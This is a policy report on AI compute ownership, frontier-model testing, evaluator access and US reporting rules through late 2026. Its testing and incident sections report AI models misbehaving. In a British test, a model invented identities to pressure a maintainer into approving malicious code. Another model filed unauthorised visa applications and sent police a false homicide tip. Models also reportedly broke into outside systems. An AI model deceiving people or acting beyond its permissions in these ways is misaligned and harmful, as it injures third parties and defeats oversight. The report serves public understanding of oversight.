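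Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, described the laboratory's arrangement for the machine in GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026): "ORNL is not buying the system, but we are leasing it." The laboratory operates the machine and provides the data, space, power and cooling. OLCF dedicates half of the computing time to Genesis and reserves the other half for paying users, including AMD itself, which will use the machine for development and testing. The Genesis half amounts to about 5,000 H100-equivalents.

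Two larger machines, Equinox and Solstice, are to follow at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, the Department of Energy promised 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Equinox, with delivery in 2026, and 100,000 for Solstice. The sizes in the table below are based on Epoch AI's database, which counts a Blackwell chip as about 2.3 to 2.5 H100s, depending on the version. The department said in October 2025 that construction of Equinox would begin immediately. But in mid-2026 Argonne still described both machines as in the planning stages, and the *Genesis Mission* page of its computing centre, ALCF, listed them as in early development.

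| Machine | H100-equivalents | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | about 44,000 | US government | Operating |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | about 10,000 | Leased by Oak Ridge from its industry partners | Operating since late 2026 |
| Equinox, Argonne | 23,000–25,000 | Unclear; partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | In early development, mid-2026 |
| Solstice, Argonne | 230,000–250,000 | Unclear; partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | In early development, mid-2026 |
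| Colossus, for comparison | 200,000 in March 2025 | xAI | Operating |

Solstice would be several times as large as any known public AI machine in the United States, so who owns it matters more than who owns all the others combined. Lockwood notes that it is unclear who is paying for it. If Oracle owns the chips and rents some of them to Argonne, Oracle will own about 240,000 more H100-equivalents and the government will gain access to some of them. If the Energy Department buys the chips, the government will own several times as much AI computing power as before. Even then, Solstice would be only slightly larger than Colossus was in March 2025, and it would have about 40% of the compute that xAI was using by the end of that year.

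The three machines mark a change in how the US government gets its supercomputers. In a timeline of its large systems, the DOE Office of Science (2026) labels Lux, Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with companies, but not older machines like Frontier and Aurora. According to GovCIO, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a conference in May 2026 that the government would neither design nor build the largest new machines itself. Under the new arrangement, the government mainly contributes what it already has, such as land, power, data and scientists, and companies supply the chips. Wright argues that this gets machines to scientists faster than an ordinary purchase. It also spares the government from owning hardware that quickly loses value. But companies get a share of the computing time during the lease, and the laboratory has less say over what happens to the machine when the lease ends.

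The older approach continues. ORNL expects a supercomputer called Discovery in 2028. Discovery and the Lux AI cluster will together cost $1 billion in public and private money, according to Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL*. The nuclear weapons agency plans two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, using Nvidia's next generation of chips (NNSA, 2026). Laboratories need these machines for weapons work and physical simulations, whether or not they ever train a frontier model. IFP doubts that the Department of Energy should try to compete on AI compute, because companies can spend so much more. It suggests that the department could do more good by coordinating others' work and taking on risks that they avoid.

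### Sites with public and private backers

Outside the United States, some of the largest planned sites have both public and private backers. Epoch AI's database lists a one-gigawatt campus in France, planned for 2028, with about 500,000 chips and investment from France and the United Arab Emirates. If the chips are Blackwells, as the database assumes, they would equal about 1.3 million H100s. That is roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and about 6% of the world's compute at that time. The site's share will be smaller when it opens, because the world total is growing.

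The database classes the French campus as mixed, so once complete it will count toward neither the public share nor the private one. The Gulf states' much larger plans raise the same problem, since Epoch AI also classes a proposed 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi as mixed. As more governments pay for part of a site that companies will run, it will be harder to tell from a count of owners who decides how the chips are used.

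## Who can build and test frontier models

A government willing to pay could rent enough chips for a frontier training run, so figures on chip ownership do not show whether any state has built a frontier model. The record of who trained the leading models is better evidence. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic led in 2024 and still offered the strongest public models in late 2026, while Chinese companies remained some months behind.

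Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) breaks down Epoch AI's list of notable models by developer. Companies working alone made 87 of the 95 models from 2025. Companies and universities made five together, academia alone made one, and other organisations made two. OpenAI had 19 models on the list, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. Companies already made nearly 90% of the listed models in 2024, according to the previous year's index.

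The list has no category for governments. Even if both of the "other" models were government projects, states would account for only about 2% of it. Counting public universities would add little to that share. Tsinghua, a Chinese state university, helped make four of the models, at least three of which must have involved partners outside academia. It is also much easier for a model to get on the list than to reach the frontier, because a model can qualify by being widely cited.

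A government could train a model in secret, but it would need a very large number of chips and a team of researchers whose absence companies would probably notice. Both Biden and Trump also planned to get the best models from industry.

### What companies use before release

A developer's staff can use a new model as soon as training ends to write code, run experiments and help build the next one, perhaps for months before the public gets it. An official who tests the model shortly before release may therefore be testing one that the company has already started to improve on.

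METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how much this matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

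The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

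METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. By that estimate, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than about 1.9 times. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the public models alone would fit a single jump with the release of Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. He says this explanation no longer fits once unreleased internal models are included.

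Anthropic's best-known figure measures the share of work Claude, its AI, leads rather than the speed of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the estimate depends on how well they can judge who led a piece of work. If employees did as much as before and Claude's 26% came on top, the total amount of work would rise by only 35%. For the total to double, Claude would also have to make people much faster at the work they still led.

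Companies' reports on themselves call for some caution. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that was too small to show much and for counting a missing answer as a negative one, but agreed that the risk was very low. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

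Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had met this threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

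### Government testers

The United States and Britain both have public bodies that test frontier models. The American one began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Britain founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023. The British government had put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute, while Congress allowed the American body up to $10 million in 2024.

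Testers at these bodies get a model before release, set it tasks such as hacking into a practice network, and try to get around its safeguards. They can then tell the developer what to fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Testing also carries risks. In one British test, according to Anthropic's account as relayed in Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

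Neither country's early access to models rests on a law that compels companies to provide it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute depends on the labs' goodwill, and that its access is under threat. The White House settled a framework for American testing in August 2026, but it is voluntary, and officials had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. A month later it remained unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does stop them, officials in Washington could end Britain's early access to American models without Britain having a say.

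CAISI is weaker than its role suggests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reports that it has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer judge the quality of its work. Its staff now report informally to a White House office, which may get their findings to decision-makers sooner but makes them less independent. In August, while the White House was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, members of Congress made similar complaints and called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026).

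### Terms for private evaluators

Some private evaluators now work inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms of these arrangements vary.

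| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, employee-like | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

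*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) gives the details of the Anthropic veto. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives the size and length of Apollo's project, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on redaction. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

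A company can redact much of an assessment even when it has no veto. In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to say so and to publish its main conclusions about risk. But readers, including officials who have not seen the full version, have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

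Transluce's restriction matters more for governments, because officials know least about internal models. Under the agreement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, with no provision for sending them to a regulator.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. By December, Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI treated the job as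 covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Congress could find out more than any of these evaluators if it wanted to. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report.

### What a government buys

When an agency subscribes to a model, the vendor usually runs it on computers it owns or rents. The agency sends questions and documents and receives answers. Google's cloud credits for the Genesis Mission work this way, although they are a gift. Government scientists will not have the model itself when the credits run out, but they will keep their results, any software they have written and what they have learned about using the model.

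A vendor can also install the weights on the government's own machines. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. A laboratory with this arrangement controls the chips, and the vendor cannot switch the model off remotely if the machine is cut off from outside networks. If the contract ended, the laboratory would be physically able to keep running its copy, but the legality would depend on the licence. The copy would soon be out of date without the vendor's researchers to build a successor.

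The Pentagon's agreements to bring eight companies' products onto classified networks could resemble either arrangement, depending on who operates the machines and what the licences allow. Trump's June 2026 memorandum addresses the risk of a supplier cutting off troops' access to a model, but a promise not to switch the model off protects the government less than a right to keep it would.

Governments can get the weights of some models for free, because several Chinese companies publish theirs. The AI Security Institute tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found that they did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. Any state with enough chips can therefore run a model about half a year behind the public frontier, and no vendor can revoke its access.

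However, the shorter lag may not mean that these models are closer in capability. If the frontier is now moving twice as fast, four to seven months represents as much progress as eight to fourteen months did before. If it is moving 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's lower figure, the lag represents about six to ten months of progress at the earlier pace, the same as in 2025. The comparison is rough because METR did not measure cyber skills separately and included models that the public cannot use.

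### Are officials catching up?

The British institute is the strongest evidence that governments have gained expertise. It measures open models, work that a government could previously have got only from companies or academics. It has recruited skilled researchers at lower pay than industry offers, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with what the leading developers are doing. Ministers have also brought its knowledge closer to government decisions. In September 2026 its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

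British officials almost certainly understand frontier models much better than they did in 2024, but the companies have probably widened their lead in knowledge because they have been learning faster and telling outsiders less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI. The most important new facts concern how quickly AI is improving AI research, and those come from internal models and records that testers may never see. Secret briefings could have narrowed the gap for a few American officials, but it is hard to believe that the government could make full use of them while CAISI has no permanent leader.

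EconoTimes reports that Anthropic recently introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model in their work. That is long enough for a first round of government tests if officials get the model on the first day. But Anthropic set the wait itself and can shorten it at any time.

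## Reporting duties in the United States, from the 2023 order to the 2026 accord

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required American developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, including planned ones. The requirement lasted almost fifteen months. Most of the order addresses federal agencies, so AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying mainly to the government, not the private sector. The duties on developers fill only part of one section.

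### What developers had to report

Biden told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require reports on very large models and very large computing clusters. The 1950 law lets presidents direct industrial production for national defence and collect information from companies.

The threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations in total during training. Anyone training or planning to train such a model had to report what the work was, how they were protecting it, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get a model to do harm. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total computing power.

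These thresholds were high for 2023. A hundred thousand H100s working at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they need 29 days to reach 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth as many operations. The cluster threshold comes to 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 100,000 in 16-bit, and the largest machine that Pilz and colleagues listed for June 2024 had fewer than 25,000. Biden was aiming at the next generation of systems. By March 2025, Colossus had two to four times the computing power set by the cluster threshold.

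Officials could demand information, but they could not use a report to stop a training run or delay a release. Anyone who wilfully refused to provide the information risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics thought Biden was stretching a law meant for defence production, but no court ruled on the question.

### What Trump ended in January 2025

The Commerce Department started with a survey. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report on their most powerful systems, especially on safety tests. Survey answers are generally confidential under the act, so outsiders cannot tell how much officials learned.

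The department proposed a permanent system in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs and cluster purchases planned for the next six months, and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies. It took comments until October but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. By then the duty to report was in force and officials had used it for a survey, but companies were not reporting routinely.

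Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed a new order directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old one. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance". He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

| Item | By January 2025 | Afterwards |
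|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large models, clusters and test results | In force; used for a survey | Ended |
| Quarterly reports | Proposed September 2024 | Never started |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers training large models | Proposed January 2024 | Never started |
| AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Operating, voluntary | Institute survived under a new name |
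| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | In force | Rewritten in April 2025; agencies kept their chief AI officers |
| Pilot scheme giving academics computing time | Operating | Survived |

The government lost the power to require reports, which was a narrow form of legal control and a source of information. No chips, money, model weights or staff moved to the companies. Since officials had never received regular reports, they lost less information than the headlines implied, but they also lost the quarterly reports they would have received. By 2026 every leading American developer would probably have been describing its training runs to the Commerce Department before they began. The reports would also have covered many models that companies now use internally before release.

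A later president could restore the reporting duty with a new order under the Defense Production Act, which is still law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act's powers.

### The order against state laws

While federal reporting lapsed, states wrote their own rules. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. It uses Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million. New York passed a similar law.

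In December 2025, Trump tried to curb state AI laws through the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025). He argued that 50 sets of state rules would burden start-ups in particular, and that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results. In the order, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. He also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that, in the administration's view, require deceptive outputs from models.

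A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the effect of such an order depends on judges, regulators and Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law, and that New York and California had passed several laws on frontier models. The Colorado case concerns discrimination, and a ruling in it would not directly remove California's reporting duty.

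If the strategy succeeded, legal control would move from state governments to the federal government, and then to the companies unless the federal government made its own rules. The proposed federal standard shows that Trump was prepared to consider mandatory reporting, at least as a way to displace stricter requirements. But the standard would have needed a legal basis, and Congress has never clearly given the Federal Communications Commission authority over AI models.

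### The June 2026 order on testing

By mid-2026 the administration wanted to see powerful models before other people did, mainly because the models could find and exploit software flaws. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Defense One (2026) attributes the delay to industry complaints about overregulation. An earlier outline had asked companies for 90 days of access before public release, but the order Trump signed on 2 June asks for up to 30.

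Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, develops classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

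The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to those trusted partners, whereas press accounts usually count back from public release. Officials could therefore see the model somewhat earlier than those accounts suggest, but they would still have no say over how the company used it internally before then.

Defense One also reports that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing. The order's wording is weaker, since Trump states only that nothing in the section on testing authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Congress could still create such a system.

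The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Congressman Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models. Both are right, because the order gives the government a way to access the models but lets companies decline to take part.

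Officials could learn more about what a finished model can do under Trump's order than under Biden's, because testers would have the model itself instead of a company's account of its own tests. But Trump's order covers less, since developers have no duty to disclose planned training runs, clusters or the security of their weights, and the classified tests are about cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's order resemble parts of Biden's, which Trump had revoked.

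The government kept the details of the resulting framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump to publish it. They argued that officials who see a model first may gain the power to deny or restrict public access to it, and that a process known only to the largest developers could give them an advantage over smaller rivals. If the groups are right about the first point, a voluntary framework could give officials more influence than its legal terms suggest, because a company that wants government contracts may hesitate to release a model when officials object.

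### What the companies signed on 29 September

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models got into outside computer systems, Trump and six executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI and ordered agencies to adopt it the same day.

The signers state that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of checks:

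1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking systems or entering them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
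4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but said they would carry them out regardless.

Sundar Pichai signed the 2026 accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Both had signed the voluntary safety commitments that Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023, and both own chips on which the leading labs train and run their models. The accord covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models wherever they run, including on Microsoft's and Amazon's chips, but it does not cover models that Microsoft and Amazon develop themselves.

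No government body checks compliance. Each company runs the first two layers and arranges the third, an outside audit, and the results go to its own board. The audit matters most for outsiders, and two signers soon had such arrangements, Anthropic with METR and OpenAI with four assessors. The accord leaves the terms open enough that a company can keep its promise of an independent assessment even if the evaluator cannot publish its findings on internal models, as at OpenAI.

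Trump called the accord "morally binding", and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. A company that advertised audits and then did not carry them out might face a claim for deceiving customers or investors. But that claim would concern only the company's honesty, and the company could avoid it by promising less.

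Reactions mostly concerned whether the accord was a beginning. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path toward an industry standard, though he thought other questions remained unanswered (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Wheeler, at the Brookings Institution, objected that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). Both Londono and Wheeler describe the accord as a form of self-regulation, but they disagree about whether self-regulation is desirable.

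### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force had its first case within the week, when Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that one of Anthropic's models had also sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia.

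The Force responded that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, calling this a national security obligation that is "not optional". But Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

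Officials learned of the applications two to five months after the model sent them, although Anthropic may also have discovered them late. California's law would probably not have helped, because its definition of a serious incident mostly concerns death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe. A duty to report lesser incidents would therefore fill a gap. However, Anthropic told the State Department before the Force issued its demand, so the disclosure is evidence that one company was willing to report, but does not show that the Force can compel a reluctant company to do so.

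The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Its 120-day deadline runs from that date and falls on 12 February 2027. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, and he and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to Stan. The president's science advisers are to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on who controls models and who is responsible for them.

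Michael's reporting system, which was still a plan in October, could become the most important of these projects because it would give companies a regular place to send information and officials a record for comparing them. The charter puts intelligence and defence officials in charge of the system, so the public may learn little about what companies report.

### Self-regulation or a new channel of information?

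VandeHei and Allen describe this as an experiment in self-government, in which Trump has endorsed a framework for companies to police themselves outside formal government monitoring. The administration describes its approach similarly. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

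The other interpretation is that Trump has been gradually rebuilding the source of information he closed in January 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the June order is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture", including the NSA's classified tests and a review period before release. The Force then also demanded incident reports and began work on a system to receive them. Companies and officials who get used to such a system may find it hard to abandon, whatever its legal status.

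| Measure | What officials receive | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Reports on planned training, security, clusters and test results | No; fine or prison |
| Trump's June 2026 order | Up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it | Yes |
| September 2026 accord | Nothing directly; auditors report to the company | Yes |
| The Force's October 2026 statement | Notice of security incidents | The Force says no, but gave no penalty |

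The accord supports only the first interpretation, since no information has to leave the company. The June order and the Force's plans support the second, but only for information. Officials have regained some of what they lost in January 2025 and may soon know things about finished models that Biden's officials did not, but they have not regained the power to compel disclosure. Federal officials had less legal control in late 2026 than at the end of 2024, because every part of the new system depended on companies' cooperation or on a demand with no stated penalty.

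A company could still have good reasons to cooperate. The administration buys AI services, controls chip exports and had already given Anthropic a direct order in June. If the Force used that kind of leverage against a company that concealed an incident, reporting would be closer to "not optional" than the lack of penalties suggests. A company that tried to avoid reporting something embarrassing would test this.

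### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Hearings on AI seem likely, and probably subpoenas too.

Subpoenas are the quickest way for Congress to shift the balance, because a committee can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement. It could ask for METR's full report on Anthropic and the White House's confidential testing framework. Companies could fight a subpoena in court, but refusing would be awkward for firms that had just promised to build public trust. Hearings would give legislators information that the federal government cannot now compel by other means, but only on matters they think to ask about.

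A lasting duty to report would require a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has resisted new AI rules, could veto one that passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Supporters might do better to attach the duty to a bill that Trump wants, such as the annual defence bill, or to a renewal of the Defense Production Act.

Supporters of legislation can cite the accord, in which six companies agreed in writing that these steps may belong in law. If Congress enacted its four layers word for word, companies would have to hire auditors, but the government would still not see the audit results unless Congress added a duty to send them to an agency.

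Congress could strengthen or weaken reporting duties. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. A bargain is plausible because the companies want relief from state rules and many legislators want federal ones. If the federal framework required reports on internal models and set penalties, the federal government would have more legal control than it had under Biden, and the next president could not revoke that control alone. If Congress overrode California's reporting duty and replaced it with only the accord, developers would have fewer enforceable obligations than they have now.

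## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race* (White House, 2025), the action plan that the president had asked for six months earlier. The plan sets out how federal agencies should keep the United States ahead in AI. Three of the president's advisers wrote it: Michael Kratsios (science), David Sacks (AI) and Marco Rubio (national security).

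The advisers called the plan's contents "policy recommendations". It is neither a law nor an executive order, so it creates no duties for companies, and a later president could ignore it. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes the plan as applying mainly to the government, as AGORA did with Biden's order.

The White House (2025) said the plan contained more than 90 actions. The plan has 103 bullet points, one of which appears twice. They fall under three "pillars": 58 on innovation, 29 on infrastructure, and 16 on diplomacy and security.

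The AI Action Plan gave companies the leading role. The government's task was to "create the conditions where private-sector-led innovation can flourish", and developers were to decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. The plan did not propose that the government train a frontier model or buy a stake in a lab. Eight months earlier, by contrast, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme.

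The plan also came without a budget. Only Congress can appropriate federal money, so when the advisers told agencies to "invest" in automated laboratories, for example, the agencies had to use money they already had or ask Congress for more. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* lists three executive orders that Trump issued to support the plan, on data-centre permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government. Executive orders bind agencies but cannot appropriate money, and Trump made both the permitting order and the export order "subject to the availability of appropriations".

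### What the advisers recommended

Some of the recommendations would remove burdens from companies. The advisers recommended that agencies find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", and consider a US state's "AI regulatory climate" before giving it AI-related funds. They also recommended reviewing Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, and past orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation". Only about six of the 103 recommendations would remove such burdens, or ten including those that loosen environmental permitting.

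Companies would also get things the government controls, mainly permits, land and help selling abroad. Agencies were to exempt more data-centre work from environmental review and make "Federal lands available for data center construction".

Trump set out the details in *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). A data centre can qualify for help if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand or if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. Trump told the Commerce Department to offer such projects financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives. He also said that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost should not normally be enough to trigger a federal environmental review. A $2 billion data centre could therefore receive $900 million in grants without the grants themselves triggering a review.

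The export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for particular countries. Federal agencies then help sell the packages the Commerce Department selects. The tools they could use include loans, guarantees, political risk insurance and equity investments. An equity investment would make a federal agency part-owner of a project abroad.

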